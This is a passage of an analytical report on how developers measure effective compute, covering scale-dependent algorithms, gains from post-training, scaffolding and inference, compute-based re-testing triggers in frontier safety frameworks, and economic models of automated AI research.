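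Small trials can even make an algorithm that is better at large scale look worse. These two curves cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, a trivial amount of compute. If they had the same slopes but crossed at 10^17 FLOP, the transformer would look about half as efficient as the LSTM in a trial at 10^16 FLOP, and a team might reasonably drop it. At 10^22 FLOP, the transformer would be 44 times as efficient as the LSTM.

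### How much past progress depended on scale

The trend in the 2024 study implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time. They tried older activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and most of the changes affected efficiency by less than 2x.

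The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency improvement of 21.7x for the modern transformer over an LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9x. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors, the total at small scale was about 76x, which leaves a gap of nearly 300x.

They then trained each design at a range of sizes. The early and modern transformers had nearly the same slope, so most refinements since 2017 seem to help equally at every scale. The LSTM's slope was clearly shallower. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the compute of a notable model in 2023, the curves imply a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for 352x. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and data, contributes a further 3.7x and also matters more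 in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

On this account, much of the apparent stream of new ideas was one old idea that helped more as training compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, used the study's first version to compare growing compute with fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the transformer.

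The 3,360x figure is much less certain than the difference in slopes because it depends on the long extrapolation, and Epoch AI warns that the slopes might change over that range. In the study's own sensitivity check, making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger changes the total to 485x or 35,860x, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the study gave 6,930x for the same period, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses that figure. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating the matter as conclusively settled.

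It is also unclear whether newer methods behave like the transformer did. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the effect of compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, has changed since late 2022. The effect was larger in each later period, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against an increase in the effect, and it does not bear on the transformer, which was already universal by then.

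Forethought thinks that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each fragment of text, as a 2x gain at every scale. Two other studies cited in Forethought's reply found that the gain grows with compute, one reporting 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Other techniques become less useful as compute grows. Filtering poor text out of the training data helps small runs, but in a study Forethought cites, it is best not to filter at all once compute is large enough.

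### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of model losses on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The line after the break in February 2026 is 7.1 times steeper than the one before.

If effective compute grows at a steady rate and loss follows a single scaling curve, the loss should instead fall by slightly less each year.

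A loss that falls seven times faster also implies much more than seven times the growth in effective compute. On a single curve, the yearly multiple is raised to about the seventh power, so growth of 1.6x a year would become about 27x. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown at that pace, with no improvement in algorithms, the new rate would be about 78,000x a year, which is absurd. Either OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually slowly before 2026, or something other than effective compute also changed.

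There is good reason to think it had been slow. Mowshowitz notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that it had been unable to exploit before. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the line is steep partly because of this backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it, whereas a lasting speed-up in research would keep it steep. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to distinguish the two explanations, but the backlog explains both the drop and the odd flatness of the earlier years.

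Loss plotted against release date reflects larger runs, better data and better methods together, so it can't be used to work out how much of the drop came from algorithms. If OpenAI had added more code resembling its own to the training data, the loss on this sample would have fallen even if the models had improved little at anything else. To separate the causes, the company would have to report the compute used for each run, and preferably also train a model with an old recipe on the new data.

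Some of the break may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, starting with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later drop look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes the sample of held-out text is small. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December 2026. It also falls over time, though losses on different texts are not directly comparable.

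### When a 4x rule tests too late or too early

A 4x rule triggers a test too late if a developer measures an efficiency gain in small trials and the gain grows with scale. Davidson's hypothetical technique is worth 1.1x in a small run and 4x in a large one. A developer that doubles its raw compute and relies on the small trial will calculate 2.2x growth in effective compute and skip the test. The true growth is 8x, which exceeds even the 6x safety buffer that Anthropic aimed for in 2023. If the gain shrinks with scale instead, as it may for data filtering, the developer could calculate 8x when true growth is 2.2x, and test too early. Testing early would waste perhaps a month of work, whereas testing late could let a model pass a capability threshold unnoticed.

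Calculating effective compute from the loss of the full-sized model avoids this error, but the result then depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 percent in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers with the flat 2x assumed.

Tests come early when the baseline is old and has a shallow curve. On the fitted curves above, a developer that trains transformers but measures effective compute in LSTM units reaches 4x after raising raw compute by only 2.8x, without inventing anything. If it switches the baseline to the transformer, it has to raise raw compute by the full 4x. That is a 6.3x step in LSTM units, so a 6x buffer calculated on the LSTM curve would no longer cover a single step, and tests would come too late even though the threshold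 is still 4x.

A change of slope that large is rare. Between the early and modern transformers, the exponent rose only from 0.089 to 0.093, so a 4x step on the new curve equals about 4.3x on the old one. A developer that refits its baseline every generation is therefore fairly safe until somebody finds a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The developer would then need to set the multiple again, preferably before the first large run.

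OpenAI's record shows another way the rule can trigger a test late. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier and a floor of zero, a 4x step from GPT-4 lowers the loss by about 0.06. That would take nearly three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and less than five months at the pace of 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a rule based only on pretraining loss might have required a full test only for GPT-4.5, which was unusually large. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, and Mowshowitz attributes almost all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

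## Post-training, scaffolding and inference compute

OpenAI may have gone 18 months without a new base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained network as GPT-4o. It attributes all the improvement in that period to post-training, mostly reinforcement learning. If that is right, a re-testing trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed the GPT-5 series as well as o3.

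Anthropic counted only the pretrained model, so its measurement leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, scaffolding such as tools, and longer thinking. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to raw training compute, though often very little, while scaffolding and longer thinking add nothing to it. Anthropic left all of these to its six-month calendar trigger, calling them "a broad category" in a footnote that links to the first systematic attempt to quantify them.

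### Compute-equivalent gain

That attempt was by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that help with different things, such as a calculator that improves arithmetic and a prompt that improves reasoning. For this they used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the technique. The calculation has four steps:

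1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of that. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20 times as much. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 20x. On question answering, it beat only a model smaller than GPT-3, for a gain of more than 7x. On translation, there was no significant gain, even though one of the tools was a translator.

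Compute-equivalent gains and growth in effective compute are measured in the same unit. Under a 4x rule, a 20x gain would count as more than two full steps if a developer applied the performance-matching definition to the finished system, but it would not count if the developer applied the definition to the pretrained model.

### What the first survey found

Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen techniques using other researchers' published results. Most were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute on at least one benchmark, and some more than 20x. The table shows a selection.

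| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20x on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26x on one language benchmark; about 2x on two others | none | 5x to 50x |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | about 9x on several benchmarks | none | 10x |
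| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x on maths problems | 0.05% | 200x |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10x on a coding test | none | 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5x on easier tests; over 67x on hard maths | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and ratings) | over 3,900x on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

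Most of the fine-tuning techniques use less than 1 percent of training compute, the limit in Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model. The scientific fine-tuning is well over the limit, as is the reinforcement learning that turned a DeepSeek base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. One percent was a sensible limit for the techniques of 2023, but reasoning training exceeded it within two years.

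The largest estimated gains are the least trustworthy, because a huge multiple can mean either that a technique is very good or that extra training compute hardly helps on that particular test. For the scientific fine-tuning, a rough extrapolation gave 1,700x on one hard maths benchmark and 5x on an easier one, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. The chain-of-thought figures come from a family of models whose largest member had trained on too little text for its size. This understated the benefit of scaling and so inflated the technique's estimated gain. A second estimate with newer models found smaller gains. Inventors of techniques also choose which benchmarks to report. The general finding still seems sound, since many examples show that cheap changes after pretraining often improve performance as much as several times the training compute would.

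### Changes to the weights

The most important technique since that survey is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1, the first model of this kind, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It converts o1's score into pretraining compute using a curve fitted to OpenAI's other models. On GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice science exam, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9x the pretraining compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

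Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the raw training compute of the models involved, but their performance on the science exam improved as much as would be expected from a ninefold increase in compute.

Epoch AI calls several parts of its method "quite suspicious". Outsiders do not know which base model each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve also does not account for pretraining improvements over the same period, so Epoch AI may have underestimated the gain. The 10x estimate is therefore accurate to about an order of magnitude, which is enough to conclude that a 4x rule missed a large gain on many tests.

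*Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing alone does not show that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

Reinforcement learning was initially such a small part of training that developers could expand it greatly with little effect on the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative budget for an older style of model, with $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the post-training budget raises the total by 2 percent. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new methods, this was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget.

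If the compute used for reinforcement learning keeps multiplying, it will not stay a small share of the total for long. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Once reinforcement learning uses half the compute budget, tripling it doubles the total, and the increase will show up even in a plain count of operations.

Better methods of reinforcement learning are harder to express as a multiple of compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a small model learning mathematics, and found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

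R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R_0 is roughly its starting value, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R climbs. Many choices of method changed only how fast R climbed, but some raised the ceiling. For example, a fix to the numerical precision of the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

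Suppose that both versions start from zero and share the same midpoint, with B equal to 1. These values are invented, but the two ceilings are real. To reach a success rate of 0.30, the old version needs 1.4x as much reinforcement-learning compute as the fixed one. It needs 5.5x as much to reach 0.50 and 10x to reach 0.51, and it never reaches 0.53. The compute multiplier for this one small repair therefore depends on the score at which it is measured, and at 0.53 it is infinite.

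Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted the second half closely. A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found extrapolations highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Compute rose tenfold from o1 to o3, which is more than three doublings. A developer that relies on such a forecast can therefore forecast only a short way into the next generation, and less far in coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks and AI research.

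### Tools, agent loops and teams of agents

Compute-equivalent gain often cannot be calculated for scaffolding. A language model with no tools cannot run a chemistry experiment, however much compute went into its training, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to adding the tools. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents and suggested comparing one agent design with another.

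*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 28 percentage points, for a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the harder questions. On those questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds, contrary to the study's prediction. A team of agents beat a simple loop of reasoning and acting for Anthropic's models but not for other companies' models. The study concludes that a score from one scaffold is a "scaffold-conditional" estimate. A developer that tests a model in only one scaffold may be measuring how well that scaffold suits the model.

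Models often perform better in their developer's own software. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can post-train other models, found that companies' own command-line tools consistently beat an open-source alternative running the same model, except with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1 percent in Anthropic's tool and 17.3 percent in the open-source one. An outside evaluator using a generic scaffold is therefore likely to underestimate what the developer, or a customer using the developer's tools, can get from the model.

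Some large gains from scaffolding depend partly on the benchmark. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 3,900 questions about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold produced a large and reliable improvement, but the best ones worked partly by turning regularities in the benchmark into program code. Somebody attacking a real computer network would find fewer such regularities. Together, several strong scaffolds fixed 97 percent of the model's original errors, more than any of them fixed alone. This is more worrying for a tester, because it suggests that a single good scaffold still leaves abilities undiscovered.

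### More computation at use

The benefit of a scaffold's design is hard to separate from the benefit of the extra computation it uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared a plain agent with three more elaborate set-ups on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with successive levels for an agent to complete. The higher a set-up scored, the more it cost. Extra thinking may have caused the better scores, or the better agents may have cost more because they got further and so played more levels.

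More inference compute alone can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs and submits a few. Davidson and colleagues found that a small version generating a million candidates per problem beat a version with about 100x its training compute generating a thousand. The 1,000x increase in inference compute therefore replaced a more than 100x increase in training compute. This works because AlphaCode can run its programs on examples and discard the bad ones. It would work less well for laboratory advice, where a wrong answer wastes weeks of someone's time.

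For reasoning models, Epoch AI tried to separate the gains from training and thinking time by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Training and thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be roughly 3x from each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as much text as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and turning it on increased the amount by a further 10 to 20 times.

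This undermines the conversion of scores into effective compute, because a score no longer corresponds to one amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of the largest training runs, estimates the compute of ordinary models from their benchmark scores, with a typical error of about 2.2x. It does not do this for o1 and o3 because they use extra inference compute. A developer comparing a new model with an old one has the same problem, because it must decide how long to let each model reason. The new model may be 3x ahead with short reasoning and 10x ahead with long reasoning, so the choice of setting could decide whether a 4x rule requires a test.

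The cost of inference limits what people can do with a model. Toby Ord argues that scaling inference gives models more time to think without making them smarter at each step, and that the cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that harder tasks do need more steps, but the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast. The falling cost matters more for re-testing, because if a test allows a fixed sum per attempt, last year's result understates what the same sum will buy from the same weights today.

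### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used roughly 100x the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

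Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose this route because post-training gave better returns and it was under pressure from competitors. Doing the same to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, the new methods let a $20 million pretraining run match the performance of a $200 million one, with $2 million of post-training in each case. The table shows those figures under different kinds of accounting, assuming a gap of six months and a 3x yearly gain from better pretraining methods.

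| What the developer counts | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4.5 | Full test under a 4x rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute in the final training run | 0.11x | no |
| Pretraining compute, adjusted for better methods | 0.17x | no |
| Pretraining compute, adjusted by Anthropic's average yearly gains for algorithms and post-training | 0.3x | no |
| Final runs of both models, as if GPT-4.5 had written training data for GPT-5 | 1.1x | no |
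| All research compute in the year (about $5 billion, then a projected $9 billion) | 1.8x | no |
| Performance of the finished model, with reasoning worth 1x to 100x | 0.1x to 10x | on some tasks |

Effective compute can exceed the 4x threshold only when it is measured by the finished model's performance. Even then, the central estimate of a 10x gain from reasoning training only offsets the smaller pretraining run, so post-training would have to be worth 40x before a test was due. It may have been worth that much in mathematics, but surely not in fiction writing. The third row fails for a different reason, which is that it uses average rates and so misses an unusual jump like the one to reasoning models.

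Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's compute total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data. The row about training data is one answer to this question, but it is hypothetical because Epoch AI's account contains no public evidence that GPT-4.5 wrote training data for GPT-5.

The result also depends on how large GPT-4.5 was. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. If GPT-5 used about as much training compute as GPT-4o, it used 0.6x as much as GPT-4.5, and a 10x gain from reasoning would raise its effective compute to 5.9x that of GPT-4.5. The same rule would then have required a test.

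Estimates of GPT-4.5's raw compute differ. The same list puts it at about 3x that of GPT-4, which is below a 4x trigger, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts it at 10x, well above the trigger. If the higher figure is right, a rule based on raw compute would have required a full test of GPT-4.5, the weaker model, but not of the stronger one.

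OpenAI tests models before release regardless of compute, so it still tested GPT-5. GPT-5 may also be an exception, since Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But despite the larger runs since then, a developer could again find a way to improve models with less compute through post-training.

### Why one multiplier does not cover these gains

A developer could try to account for post-training by multiplying effective compute by a standard allowance, as Anthropic did informally with its figure of 3x a year. The allowance would be wrong for most individual tasks. About 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one in which models guess where a photograph was taken. The gains tend to be largest where a computer can check the answer. An average over all tasks would therefore overstate progress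 in creative writing and understate it in programming, which matters because safety tests measure a few particular abilities.

A developer also cannot estimate the combined gain from known techniques by multiplying their individual gains. Multiplying the highest gains in the table of techniques above gives an implausible figure of more than 300 billion. Many techniques correct the same mistakes, so a second technique has less to correct. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another to a mid-sized model, its success rate rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent overall, but three of the six additions slightly lowered it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in general, though they found few studies that report results for techniques both separately and together.

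A stronger base model often gains more from the same technique. Chain of thought helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. A developer that measures a technique's value on its last model and applies that figure to the next may therefore underestimate the gain. A gain that changes with scale also makes the compute multiple ambiguous, because the extra compute an unimproved model would need to catch up differs from the compute the improvement would save at the same performance.

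A developer may not know that someone else has improved its model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. An improvement that costs 1% of that would be $500,000, and one that costs 0.01% would be $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one. In April 2023, the most popular new project on GitHub was AutoGPT, a program outsiders wrote to turn GPT-4 into an agent. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model and cut off a dangerous application, but it loses both abilities if it releases the weights or someone steals them.

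### One round of elicitation as a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Davidson and colleagues recommended the same view in 2023, together with a safety buffer.

If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, that remains true for as long as the weights exist, but if the model fails, the developer has learned only that the test's techniques and budget did not elicit the ability. Suppose a model fails in March, and in September somebody publishes a scaffold worth 10x as much compute on the same task. The model's weights and effective compute have not changed, so a compute trigger does not require a re-test, yet the model may now be over the threshold. A developer that treats test results as a lower bound on capability therefore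 has to re-test old models as well as new ones, or leave enough margin in March for techniques invented by September.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, objects to relying on a lower bound on capability, because testing is meant to establish what a model cannot do. The objection is fair, but no test can supply a true upper bound, so the margin has to come from judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. It also says that the company has treated some models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This is probably the most practical use of a lower bound, although it works only when the model is visibly close to the threshold.

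Good tests arguably include most of these gains already. OpenAI tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Anthropic's 2025 policy required basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and had testers consider the scaffolding and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. If a test in March uses an agent loop with a compute-equivalent gain of 10x, a customer who adopts the same loop in June adds no risk beyond what the test measured, and only improvements on the loop would. This is a strong argument against adding all of a technique's compute-equivalent gain to a test result.

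It assumes that testers draw out a model's full capabilities. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting under the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in earlier testing. The commenter considered the risk low because the models were still far from the thresholds, but that reason will stop applying as models improve.

Even thorough testers can use only techniques that exist on the day of the test. In 2021, researchers trained a model to pick the best of many answers to maths problems by judging whether the final answer was right. Two years later, others trained a model to judge each step of the reasoning, and Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about 8x over judging the final answer alone. A tester using the best method of 2021 would have missed that gain. Similarly, testers using the best prompts and scaffolds of early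 2024 could not have found out what reasoning training would do for GPT-4o or a similar model that autumn.

Anthropic tried to allow for this by asking whether a model would stay below its thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It left a margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, in the months after the test. But "widely accessible" excludes techniques that depend on confidential information or large custom infrastructure, which a rival laboratory or government would have. Anthropic also conceded that estimating such future effects is "very difficult given the state of research today".

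OpenAI relies more on noticing when re-testing is needed. It monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", at no set interval. If a model has tested below the company's "High" threshold, fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. That presumption is reasonable for a small adjustment of tone or format. But reasoning training also changes the weights of an existing model, and somebody has to recognise that it differs from a small adjustment before the exception applies.

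## What kinds of gain automated AI research would produce

Automated AI research means that AI systems do a large share of the work of improving AI systems. A fairly simple argument suggests that it would mostly produce gains that raw training compute does not measure and that effective compute measures only in part. A developer can start more copies of a model within minutes, while new chips and power plants take years to arrive. The extra copies would therefore work mainly on what they can change without new hardware: algorithms, training data, post-training and scaffolding. They would first take over the tasks that need few resources and are quick to check. A growing share of progress would then come without any growth in raw training compute.

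The argument is weakest in its account of compute. Developers are buying chips very fast, and people disagree about how much adding researchers can achieve without more compute for their experiments.

### How fast labour and compute can grow

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models the number of AI researchers a company can run as A × K / c, where A is the quality of its algorithms, K is the compute it sets aside for running models, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the outset. Suppose a company has enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers. If better algorithms cut the compute each one needs to a third, at the same level of ability, the same chips can run 30,000. AI labour can therefore grow without new hardware, and each efficiency improvement adds more AI researchers to look for the next one.

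Compute is growing, though. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, and will continue to do so in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of frontier companies at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in 2026, which gives them more money for chips. The leading labs can't outgrow the world indefinitely. Most of the world's AI compute is still outside them, but they can only absorb it once. After that, Epoch AI notes, their growth would depend on total chip production, and companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

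So the claim that compute grows slowly is more likely to hold in a few years than today. It also holds better over short periods. Economists who model automated research usually keep hardware fixed because they expect a sudden acceleration to end before many new chips arrive. The old calendar triggers covered three to six months. If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows about 1.5x in three months and 2.2x in six, so treating it as fixed is only a rough approximation even over those periods.

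### The production function behind the dispute

Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. K is now the compute available for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI systems, and F combines them into research effort. θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before.

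The dispute is about F:

F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and research effort has an upper limit however many researchers the company adds. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more labour always helps. At exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

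The table shows how much research effort grows when compute stays fixed and labour increases. It assumes a weight of 0.45 on compute and equal starting amounts of both inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour grows 2x | Labour grows 10x | Labour grows 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 3.5x | 12.6x |
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 5.1x | 41x |

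The last three rows are almost the same when labour doubles. They differ clearly only when labour grows tenfold or more, so the dispute is hard to settle from experience so far. A company could speed up its research by 50% with AI's help and still learn almost nothing about whether the next hundredfold increase in labour would multiply its progress by 2 or by 40.

More researchers can save compute by choosing experiments better, designing them more carefully and trying ideas at small scale first. But somebody eventually has to test an idea in a large run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that companies with little compute find it harder to run experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

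Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to that by using far more compute per employee, it is treating the two as substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Frontier runs had grown so large that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. With this change, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

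The data are too thin to choose between these answers. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a press report that put OpenAI's 2024 figure at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has better data behind it but doesn't account for the growing size of the models researchers need to test.

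Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over, a company can run a thousand times as many useful trials on the same chips. But small trials can be misleading when a method's benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's did, and automated researchers would then need large runs too. They might also become better than people at extrapolating from small runs, which would ease the compute bottleneck without new hardware, but nobody has shown this yet.

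### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

The strongest claim for software-driven progress is that it could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume AI research is already fully automated and ask what happens when cumulative research effort doubles. If software efficiency more than doubles, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If it less than doubles, progress slows.

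In the production function, the condition for runaway growth is stricter when compute is a bottleneck. With σ above 1, runaway growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With σ below 1, it requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find this fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops the assumption of full automation and separates gains in capability, which let AI perform more research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the tasks already automated. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run, the company spreads its chips over more work without gaining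 the equivalent of more researchers.

The study estimates that each doubling of research effort produces 3.45 doublings in capability and 1.07 in efficiency, with 1 as the break-even point for each. The 95 percent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the study's simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over whether algorithms improve 3x or 10x a year therefore matters here too. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the 49 percent figure holds only if experiments don't limit progress, which critics dispute.

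*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different calculation and reaches a more cautious result. It finds that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough estimate based on engineers' self-reported productivity puts the current figure at about 9 percent and rising. Even that may be too high. The best models gain about 15 points a year, which at 9 percent per point would make research 3.6 times as productive every year, and self-reports are weak evidence for a gain that large.

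### Why a compute bottleneck would still change the mix

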